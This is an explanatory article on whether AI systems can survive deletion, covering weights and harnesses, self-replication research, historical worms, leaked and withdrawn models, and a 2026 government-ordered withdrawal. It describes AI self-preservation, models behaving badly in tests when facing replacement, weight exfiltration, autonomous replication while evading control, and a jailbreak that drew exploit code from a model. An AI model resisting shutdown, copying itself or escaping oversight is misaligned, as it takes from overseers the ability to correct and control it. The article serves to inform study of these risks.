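# Can AI programs outlive their deletion? Self-replication, surviving copies and data from the internet

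## What would it mean for an AI program to outlive its deletion?

An AI system is software, so it can exist in several places at once. A company that shuts down a chatbot or an automated assistant stops only the copy it controls. Other copies may remain on other people's computers, and a sufficiently capable system might have made some of them itself. Parts of the system may also remain in saved notes or in the data developers use to train later systems. AI safety researchers use the word *persistence* for continued operation despite attempts at shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks from advanced AI, lists abilities of this kind among those a system would need before people could lose control of it. But a system can often persist without any special abilities. For example, someone who downloaded a model last year can still run it today, even if its developer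 has since shut down its own copy.

Whether a system has outlived its deletion depends on what it consisted of and on which parts somebody removed.

### The parts of an AI system

Today's best-known AI systems are built on a *model*, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Training produces a file of numbers called the *weights*, which hold everything the model has learned, including languages, facts, programming skill and manner. A mid-sized model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, about as much as a dozen films. The file does nothing until software loads it on a host machine, usually one with powerful graphics chips, and runs it to produce output, a process called *inference*. One running copy on particular hardware is an *instance*. A popular service runs many instances of the same weights, and one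 conversation may pass through several of them in different data centres.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To let it do anything else, developers wrap it in a *harness*, ordinary software that passes messages to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as sending an email or running a program) and feeds the results back. An *agent* is a model and its harness working towards a goal. It also has instructions written by its operator and a memory made up of logs and notes that the harness saves. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so any information an agent retains from last week is text that the harness has added to the model's input again.

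Suppose a small travel company runs an agent that answers its customers' email. If the instance crashes, the company loses little more than what the agent had not yet saved. If the host machine burns, the company loses every file stored only on that machine. Without the instructions and notes, the agent can write email as well as before, but it has no information about the customers. Without the harness, the model can still compose a reply but cannot send it. A programmer can replace the harness, often with free software. The weights are the hardest part to replace. If they are lost, the company still has the instructions and customer history, but it must find another model to use them.

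Engineers already separate these parts for reliability. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article by the company that makes the Claude models, describes an early design that kept the session log, the harness and the agent's workspace together in one container, a sealed-off compartment of a server. When the container failed, the session was lost. In the later design the log sits outside the container, so a new harness can read it and resume from the last recorded event, and a new workspace can replace a failed one. The change was meant to keep customers from losing work, but it also means that switching off one machine no longer ends what the agent was doing.

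### What people mean by deletion

The mildest form of deletion is to stop an instance. The weights stay on the disk, and the operator can start another instance from them at any time.

A company can also close one way of reaching a model while leaving another open. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026. OpenAI kept the model available through its API, the channel by which other companies' software sends requests to a model. GPT-4o was therefore still running, although people who used only the app could no longer reach it. OpenAI has since set 14 January 2027 as the API shutdown date for two versions of GPT-4o.

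Retirement goes further, but it doesn't necessarily delete the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's current and former models, uses "retired" for models to which requests fail. OpenAI's corresponding label is "shutdown", which means that the standard API no longer accepts requests for the model, though some customers may still be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Neither label specifies what happens to the model's file. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number, but it describes keeping the files as a low-cost step. A retired model can also remain partly in service. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to Anthropic's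 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, continued to offer it to all paying subscribers of its chat site.

Removing a model for good requires finding and erasing every copy of its weights, including backups and copies on partners' servers. This works only if nobody outside has taken a copy. The essay *On model weight preservation* considers an AI so dangerous that its developer must shut it down at once. It argues that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could *exfiltrate* them (move them out of the place where their owner keeps them, without permission). On this view, Anthropic ought to break its preservation promise in such an emergency.

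### Who can reach the weights

Erasure is possible in principle for a *closed* model, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Users exchange text with the model but never receive the weights. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights and run them. The developer can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies people already have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. What a closed model can do today is therefore likely to be possible soon with models that their developers can't erase.

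A language model consists of data on a computer, but because of how inference works, it cannot normally copy itself the way a program copies a file (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*). The software loads the weights into the chips, converts the incoming text into numbers, and passes those numbers through the weights to get a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights shape every step of this calculation but never appear in the input, and the model has no more access to them than a person has to a list of their own brain connections. The mathematician John von Neumann reasoned much earlier that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself to work from.

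Tools change this for some agents but not others. An agent built on a closed model may have full use of a workspace with files and commands, but the weights are on the developer's servers, and the harness reaches them by sending requests over a network. Copying the whole workspace would not copy the model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, therefore treat models accessed through an API as unable to transfer their own weights. Such a model would first have to get into the servers that hold them.

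By contrast, an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine may have the weights in an ordinary file on the same disk as the harness. If the harness lets the model issue commands and the machine's permissions allow it, the agent can copy that file like any other, without the model reading its weights. The agent may not even need the local file, since the developer has published the same weights for download.

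### Four routes to persistence

An AI system can continue after the removal of its main instance in four ways, and each preserves different parts.

| Route | What survives | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copies held by people | The weights, exactly | The notes and memory of the instances that stopped; the developer's updates and monitoring |
| Copies the system makes | Weights, harness, instructions and notes, so far as the system transfers them | Anything it leaves behind; the operator's hardware and budget |
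| Notes and instructions run by another model | Goals, records and working habits in written form | The weights, and the abilities and manner they held |
| Traces in training data | Scraps of knowledge, style or behaviour that a later model learns | The weights, the memory and any activity in progress |

Copies held by people require nothing of the system. Someone keeps a file and has a computer good enough to run it.

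An AI system must do more than transfer a file to replicate itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the term *self-replication* for an agent that deploys a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software that the code needs). Air and colleagues give a similar list, but with the prompts (the agent's written instructions) in place of the runtime environment. By either standard, 54 gigabytes of weights sitting unused on a stolen server would not count as a replica.

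Notes and instructions take up far less space. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that a small set of text files defines an OpenClaw-style agent. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that calls on a language model for its thinking. Such an agent can spread by copying those files, but it depends on outside resources, above all on somebody's model. Ordinary users do something similar by hand. Anthropic's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* suggests that people who miss a retired model ask its successor to review their favorite conversations and write itself instructions based on them.

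The remaining way for a model to outlive its deletion is through the training of later models. Developers train models partly on text from the internet, which now includes the output of earlier models and much writing about them. Developers can also deliberately train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*. Either way, the new model has its own weights. In Hintze's classification of the ways a language model might reproduce, copying the weight file passes on the weights exactly, while training a new model on the old one's output passes on only part of the old one's knowledge.

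### Being able to copy and trying to copy

A copy may start successfully but soon be shut down, because nobody pays for its rented server or because the owner of a hijacked one notices it. Researchers therefore use a broader term, *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA), for a system that copies itself, obtains the resources to keep running and adjusts to obstacles, all without human help. *RepliBench*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test suite that divides the replication part of ARA into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers, getting the money or computing power to run them, and keeping access to those computers while staying out of human control.

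A system needs all four, so a weakness in one can stop it. If each worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only about two times in five. The institute does not claim that a model that passes every separate test could carry out the whole sequence in the real world.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how AI instances could keep running as a "shadow population" after an organisation believes it has decommissioned them. They would use resources and take actions that others could still trace to the organisation, although nobody there would be overseeing them any more.

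All of this concerns *capability*, which is whether a system can do something when it tries. *Propensity* is whether it tries. Air and colleagues separate the two for self-replication and measure only capability. The travel company's agent might be able to copy its weight file to another server but never do so, because answering email doesn't require it. Another agent might try to copy itself at the first sign of a shutdown but fail because it can't get past a password. A test in which researchers tell a model to replicate is evidence about capability, but almost no evidence about what the model would do unasked.

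The two also need different remedies. Training a model to be less inclined to copy itself does little to stop a person who orders it to, or who retrains an open-weight model until it complies. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) list autonomous replication and self-preservation as separate properties that could contribute to loss of control, by which they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A system might have either property without the other, and neither matters for copies held by people.

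### When is it still the same system?

A system has survived if the one running now is the same one that ran before, but this is less clear for AI than for a person or a car. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on how courts could tell AI agents apart, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that whoever copies an agent has to choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far as well. Two copies can then diverge, making it unclear which of them, if either, is the original.

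Two downloaded copies of a model are the same in that they have the same weights, much as two printings of a novel are the same novel. If a stranger starts up the model that the travel company's agent ran on, the agent does not come back, because the stranger has none of its notes. A copy that an agent makes of itself, including its notes, is much closer to the original. The two match when the copy is made, and then each builds up its own history. An operator who deletes only one of them has not got rid of the system.

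Arbel and colleagues doubt that moving a model's weights out of a laboratory would always count as an escape by the deleted agent. The agent may consist of more than weights. Its goals may also be what philosophers call *indexical*, meaning that only this very agent can fulfil them, so a copy's success would not count. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's promise to keep old weights, which the company made partly because some models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement. Arbel and colleagues argue that the promise can reassure a model only if the stored system has the same goals as the one facing shutdown.

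When another model takes over an agent's notes, the files stay the same and the work continues, but a different mind does it, much as a job in an office continues when a new person takes it over. If someone then replaces the harness and rewrites the notes a line at a time, the case raises the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced its planks one by one until none of the originals remained. Traces in training data are an even weaker basis for saying that a program has survived. A later model that has picked up a predecessor's turns of phrase resembles it, but few people would call the two the same.

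Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as one AI mind, even when the model is running normally. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two views without choosing between them, both based on the idea that a model can take on different characters, or personas. On the first view, a mind is a stretch of a single conversation in which one persona is active, so a change of persona partway through brings a new mind. On the second, a mind is the machinery inside the model that produces the persona, and every conversation in which that persona appears belongs to the same mind. The first view implies that a mind ends whenever someone closes a chat window, and that storing the model's weights does not preserve it.

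Someone who wants to get rid of a system doesn't need an answer if they know what they object to. A developer worried about a dangerous skill must delete the weights, because they contain the skill and anyone who runs them can use it. If the travel company's agent has started sending threats to customers, the company may need to destroy the agent's instructions and notes, along with every copy that another model could use, but could leave the weights in place.

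## How do programs copy themselves, and why were early ones hard to remove?

Programs were copying themselves from one computer to another decades before the first large language model. They were tiny by comparison, but people spent two days removing one of them and never fully removed another. Even earlier, in the 1940s, John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, and his answer also applies to software.

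### A description used twice

A machine that builds things from plans can build a copy of itself if it has a plan of itself. The copy also needs the plan, or it can't reproduce. But if the plan counts as part of the machine, the plan has to contain a drawing of itself, which has to contain a smaller drawing, and so on.

Von Neumann avoided this by leaving the plan out of the plan. His design, as *From Idea to Reality* describes it, has three units and an information tape. The building unit reads the description on the tape and constructs whatever machine it specifies. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit runs the other two. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls these units A, B and C, and writes the description of any machine X as f(X). The complete parent is then (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), and it reproduces as follows:

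1. C starts B, which copies the tape, so that there are two copies of f(A + B + C).
2. C starts A, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C.
3. A joins the new units to the second tape.

The offspring is another (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), which can do the same again. The tape describes the three units but not itself, which avoids the endless series of drawings. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes a version for a grid of cells, in which the parent builds an inactive machine and then must switch it on with a starting signal.

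Simpler mechanisms can produce copies, but according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university course notes, von Neumann wanted machines that could also evolve. If B makes a mistake in copying the tape, the offspring builds its own offspring from the altered tape and so passes on the change.

A very short program can use the same method. This one, in the programming language Python, prints its own source code:

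```
plan = 'print("plan =", repr(plan))\nprint(plan)'
print("plan =", repr(plan))
print(plan)
```

The first line stores the program's other two lines as text under the name `plan`, with `\n` standing for the line break between them. The second line prints `plan =` followed by the stored text, which `repr` puts in quotation marks with the line break written as `\n` again. This reproduces the first line. The third line prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces the second and third lines. The same text therefore serves as both data and instructions, the two jobs of von Neumann's tape. Programmers call such a program a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It is harmless because it only puts text on a screen and nothing runs that text.

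A *worm* is a program that spreads from computer to computer by copying itself. It seldom needs such an ingenious method, because computers store programs in the same form as other data, so a machine can both run a program's file and send it over a network.

### Creeper and the Xerox worm

In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a program called Creeper for the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file on one machine, stop, then move itself and its files to another machine and continue there. At first it only moved, but Ray Tomlinson then changed it so that it sometimes copied itself as well.

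Creeper's makers ran it a few times, with permission from the other sites' operators, to show that a program could move to wherever there was spare computing power. It could have visited at most 28 machines, because only 28 Arpanet sites ran the operating system it needed. Many accounts call Creeper the first computer virus and say it infected the network, but Tomlinson disagreed in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*.

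Even so, Tomlinson could see how a bug might stop a well-meant copying program from recognising places it had already visited, so that it went on copying itself forever. His second program, Reaper, went from machine to machine looking for copies of Creeper and shutting them down. It was hard to know when every copy was gone. With 28 machines, Reaper could keep a list and visit them all, provided the network stayed connected. When an interviewer asked whether something similar could clear modern viruses from the internet, Tomlinson thought about it for 45 seconds and said it would be impractical.

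Unlike Creeper, the worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center could recover from removal. Shoch and Hupp wanted computations that would survive the loss of a machine. They had more than 100 computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. Each worm consisted of several *segments*, one per machine, which regularly sent one another status reports. If a segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost, and one of them found an idle machine and loaded a copy of the program onto it. The simplest worm did nothing else. Anyone could reclaim a computer by restarting it, but the worm then took over another. Three or four segments were enough to keep a worm running when it lost one.

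One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted one, it ran normally for a moment, received the worm's program and crashed again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. Every computer that loaded the bad copy crashed, so the worm remained a segment short and kept trying other machines. The building was large, some machines were behind locked doors, and nobody could tell which ones held running segments. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency message that ordered every segment to stop. The message stopped the worm, but left 100 crashed machines around the building.

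One worm could also become two if somebody disconnected the cable between two segments, because each would treat the other as dead and recruit a replacement. Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. They also wrote a separate program that watched the network and could shut down a worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran until somebody stopped them, in one case for over a month.

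### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice. It destroyed no files, but it ran so many copies of itself on each machine that the machine slowed down or stopped.

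Nobody officially counted the infections. The usual figure is 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, that number came from the press. Someone at MIT had estimated that the worm infected a tenth of the university's machines, and the press reportedly applied that proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. This is probably the better estimate, because not every site had the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT.

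Shutting down an infected computer was enough to remove its copy of the worm, but other infected machines could send the worm straight back. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), whose chronology draws on emails and other reports.

Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. According to the court, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally didn't add another if it did. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who studied the program, describes the rule differently: one copy in seven never checked for others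 and so never shut itself down. Under either rule, copies would pile up on any machine the worm reached often enough, and Morris had badly underestimated how often that would be. The load on one machine at the University of Utah rose to 100, when the normal level for such a machine outside working hours was under 10.

Incomplete repairs also kept the worm going. The worm could enter a computer in several ways, and the first repair programmers circulated blocked only one. On the afternoon of 3 November, staff at Purdue found that machines with this repair had been reinfected. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the repair was not enough but had not publicised this.

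News travelled slowly because it went over the network that the worm was clogging. Many sites had also disconnected for safety, and GAO points out that this kept them from hearing about repairs. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at nine that night. Morris was alarmed at how fast the worm was spreading and had a friend at Harvard post anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they took more than a day to get through. Most sites were still clear of the worm by the evening of 4 November, two days after its release.

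### Conficker

Twenty years later, a worm called Conficker infected millions of computers running Microsoft Windows. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, dates the worm's release to 21 November 2008. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a report for ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, says it first appeared in October. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw Conficker exploited on 23 October, four weeks before the November release date. Many people never installed it. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unprotected in January 2009.

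Estimates of Conficker's peak ran as high as 15 million machines, though many researchers thought that too high. A year after the worm's release, the Rendon Group estimated that its two earliest versions were on between 5 and 13 million computers. The range is wide because researchers counted about 6 million internet addresses, and several computers can share one address. Microsoft counted 1.7 million infected machines at the end of 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker Worm Remains Ongoing Threat* (2012). Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) still found nearly a million, six years after defenders had taken over the addresses that infected machines contacted for orders. These counts used different methods, so they show only roughly how fast the worm declined.

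Conficker lasted partly because it interfered with its own removal. It turned off Windows' automatic updates and, as Piscitello explains, reset the restore point so that owners couldn't use it to return the computer to its state before the infection. A later version blocked access to the websites of Microsoft and the main antivirus companies. From the end of December 2008, the worm also spread on USB drives. Someone could save their files to a drive, clean the computer thoroughly and then reinfect it by plugging the drive back in. A company could reinfect its whole network this way.

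The other cause was users' failure to install security updates. People with pirated copies of Windows were much less likely to install them, which may be why so many of the remaining infections were in India, Brazil and other countries where such copies were common. By 2011 the worm was spreading mainly through weak or stolen passwords, which Microsoft's update did not fix.

Conficker's creators planned to send it commands, but a coalition of companies and researchers largely prevented this. The coalition's members considered that their greatest success, but told the Rendon Group that their greatest failure was being unable to get the infected machines cleaned. A copy that received no commands still stayed on its computer and could still infect others. According to Asghari and colleagues, the attackers eventually abandoned Conficker, so those million machines were running a program that nobody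 was using anymore.

### Why no detector can be perfect

A perfect virus detector would seem to be a great help in such cases, but Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved in the 1980s that nobody can write one. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered copy. His proof works by contradiction:

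1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a new program, P, that contains D and uses it to examine P's own text. P can obtain that text by the method of the self-printing program above.
3. Make P do nothing if D answers "virus", and infect other programs if D answers "not a virus".
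4. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

D is wrong about P in both cases, so it is not perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every possible detector.

The result rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program and always reaches an answer. It leaves open a detector that is right about nearly all the programs people actually meet, or one that catches every virus but raises some false alarms. For example, a detector that called every program a virus would never miss one. P defeats only the detector inside it, and a different detector might classify it correctly. Antivirus software works in practice by searching for code from known viruses and for suspicious behaviour.

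The Morris worm and Conficker were hard to remove because people had trouble reaching all the infected machines and keeping them clean. Cohen's theorem also explains very little of this difficulty, because people could recognise both worms. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the Morris worm within hours, and tools for removing Conficker were available while millions of machines still had it.

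### Programs that evolved

The worms described so far made exact copies of themselves, apart from accidents like the one at Xerox. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra to see what would happen if the copies varied. Tierra is a simulated computer with its own programming language, so the programs inside it cannot run anywhere else. Ray started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. The simulator introduced random errors, and when the memory filled up it deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Shorter programs that copied themselves faster soon appeared. Some were parasites 45 instructions long, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Some neighbours then evolved resistance.

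Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, gives each program its own memory and can reward useful calculations with extra processing time. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to perform the most complex rewarded calculation. None did so when the simpler calculations earned no reward. Both systems constantly deleted programs, and none lasted long, but lines of descent continued because some programs copied themselves before they were deleted.

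Ordinary software does not evolve so readily, because most random changes break it. Ray had designed Tierra's language so that altered programs would often still work. Hintze ran an experiment without that precaution, using very small language models. Each model learned to write out a 1,791-byte program, which trained the next model to write out the same program. Over three generations, the models produced 60 offspring programs. Forty-three were exact copies, and the other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal.

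### What is different about language models

All these programs were small. The first part of the Morris worm to reach a new machine was 99 lines long, and it ran on ordinary university computers. A model with 54 gigabytes of weights takes far longer to send and needs much more powerful hardware. Hintze argues that these demands would make the covert spread of a current large model easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that. Models that spread as exact copies of a weight file would also not evolve as the programs in Tierra did.

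The early programs also had fixed logic. Every copy of the Morris worm had the same few ways into a computer, and once administrators had closed them all, no copy could come up with another. Conficker went through five versions in less than five months, but only because its creators kept rewriting it, partly to get around the people who were blocking it. When a command fails, an agent built on a language model may respond to the error message by writing a different command, without anyone having to rewrite the agent.

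## What happens to the copies people hold when a developer withdraws a model?

Some language models have outlived attempts to remove them because people downloaded the weights, kept them and passed them on. The models didn't have to copy themselves as worms did. The best-known cases are a model that leaked from Meta in 2023 and one that Microsoft published and then withdrew in 2024.

### The LLaMA leak

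On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers a family of language models called LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. Researchers at universities, government bodies and other organisations could apply for access, and those Meta approved could download the weights under a licence that banned commercial use.

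This arrangement lasted a week before someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link for downloading the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down, and anyone who has the file can keep sharing it. CyberScoop reported that several of these downloads were soon circulating, and someone proposed adding a link to one of them on Meta's own page for the model. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

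Meta also tried to get the copies taken down. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, went to GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. Meta complained about one project and alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of it infringed Meta's rights as much as the original did. GitHub applied the notice to the whole family of 403 projects. It could do this from a single notice because it hosted them all and had a record of who had copied from whom.

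Nobody had a record of the BitTorrent downloads or of the files on people's own disks. Ray Tomlinson's Reaper could find and delete Creeper because Creeper could run on only 28 machines, but Meta had no list of the computers that might hold LLaMA.

In June 2023 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent Meta a letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They accepted that open access helps researchers find and fix flaws. But they argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would always be available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. Approved researchers using an API would have received only the model's answers, so they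 could not have leaked the weights.

### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, an open-weight model, for anyone to download. A few hours later Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The next day, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for missing a required step, toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. Microsoft had therefore withdrawn the model because nobody had done the test, not because the model had failed it.

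By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back on the same two sites, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. The hosting company OctoAI had also begun running the model for its customers under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching its catalogue for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

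More than two years later, in July 2026, the Hugging Face page for one re-uploaded copy, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, still showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The copy was plainly easy to get, though the figure is not a count of users, because one person or automated system can download the same files many times and some people who download a model never run it.

Microsoft was also in a weaker legal position than Meta, which could argue that nobody had permission to republish LLaMA. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard free-software licence that lets anyone redistribute the work and does not let the publisher withdraw that permission.

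*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on advanced open-weight models, states that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that people can bypass its built-in safeguards. The developer also loses the ability to repair it. If Microsoft had finished the test, found a fault and published a corrected version, that version would have replaced the first only where people chose to install it. Millions of Windows users never installed the update that blocked Conficker, even though they had no reason to prefer the flawed version, whereas someone who wants a model with fewer restrictions has a reason to keep the flawed one.

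Publishing a model makes recall impossible only if somebody keeps a copy. If nobody had downloaded WizardLM-2 in those few hours, deleting it would have worked. But a developer can't count on nobody downloading a model that people want, and has no way to confirm that nobody did.

### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

People also change the models they download, most commonly by *fine-tuning* them, which means training them a little further on new examples. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft could withdraw WizardLM-2, but Mixtral-8x22B stayed available, and anyone with suitable training data could fine-tune it again.

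Deleting a model doesn't delete the versions fine-tuned from it either. If Meta had somehow erased every copy of LLaMA, a full copy of a fine-tuned version would still have worked, because it has its own complete set of weights. The exception is a fine-tuned version published only as a small file of changes, which is useless without the original. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA to make a chatbot called Alpaca, which, according to the senators' letter, went offline shortly after its release because it gave false information and troubling responses. Closing Alpaca likewise had no effect on LLaMA.

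Compression makes a model easier to keep. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, and other people then round them to fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. The Hugging Face user MaziyarPanahi offers WizardLM-2 in six sizes, from 8 bits per weight down to 2, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*. The largest LLaMA model is 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 33 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the 13-billion-weight model shrinks from 26 gigabytes to 6.5, which fits easily on a laptop. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the programmer Simon Willison ran that model on a MacBook Pro, and that someone else ran the largest one on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

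These changes make copies harder to find. A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by a short fingerprint computed from its contents, but rounding or retraining the weights changes the fingerprint. The changes also make it harder to say what a developer would have to remove. A compressed copy keeps most of the original's abilities, and a fine-tuned copy usually does too, though its manner may be quite different and it may no longer refuse the requests that the original refused.

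### Two models withdrawn in one evening

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a US government order, although it said one of them had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

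The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable returned the next day. Mythos came back more gradually, starting with some US organisations.

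The withdrawal worked because the weights of a model that a company serves through an API never leave the company's servers, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Fable's users never saw its design or source code either, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. When Anthropic stopped answering, its customers had their old conversations and whatever software they had built around the model, but nothing that could produce another answer. (A competitor could have used its collected answers for distillation, but that would have produced a different model.)

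Customers could also reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic had to restore access on these separately. Even so, Anthropic had to deal with only a few large companies, which it had contracts with and could easily contact, while Meta had to deal with an unknown number of strangers.

Central control also let Anthropic change the model's safeguards before anyone could use it again. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Every user got the classifier when Fable returned. It also blocks harmless requests more often, and users cannot avoid that by going back to the version of 9 June.

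But switching off one model does not remove an ability that others share. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic used this finding to argue against the order, so it had an interest in the result. If the finding is right, the skill that had alarmed the government was still available in other models during the more than two weeks that users went without Fable.

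Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The same method would have done little about LLaMA. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that only access to a hosted model crosses a border, not the model itself. Export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish a model, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them in the right places.

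### Models that developers keep

Anthropic could bring Fable back because it had stopped serving the model but still had the weights. In November 2025, the company promised to also keep the weights of models it retires for good, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on. It said it wanted to avoid irreversible steps and be able to offer old models again. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to store the interview with the weights.

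Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic kept it on the chat site for paying subscribers and offers it through the API to people who ask, saying it intended to approve requests freely. The company also gave the model a newsletter, where it was to publish an essay a week for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models.

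The promise doesn't require Anthropic to run a stored model for anyone, but Anthropic can show that it has kept a particular model by running it. A company that says it has deleted a model has no comparable way to show that it did.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times ordered companies to destroy models built with data they should not have used. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, by analogy with making a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. A company that deleted only the data and kept the model would keep most of the benefit.

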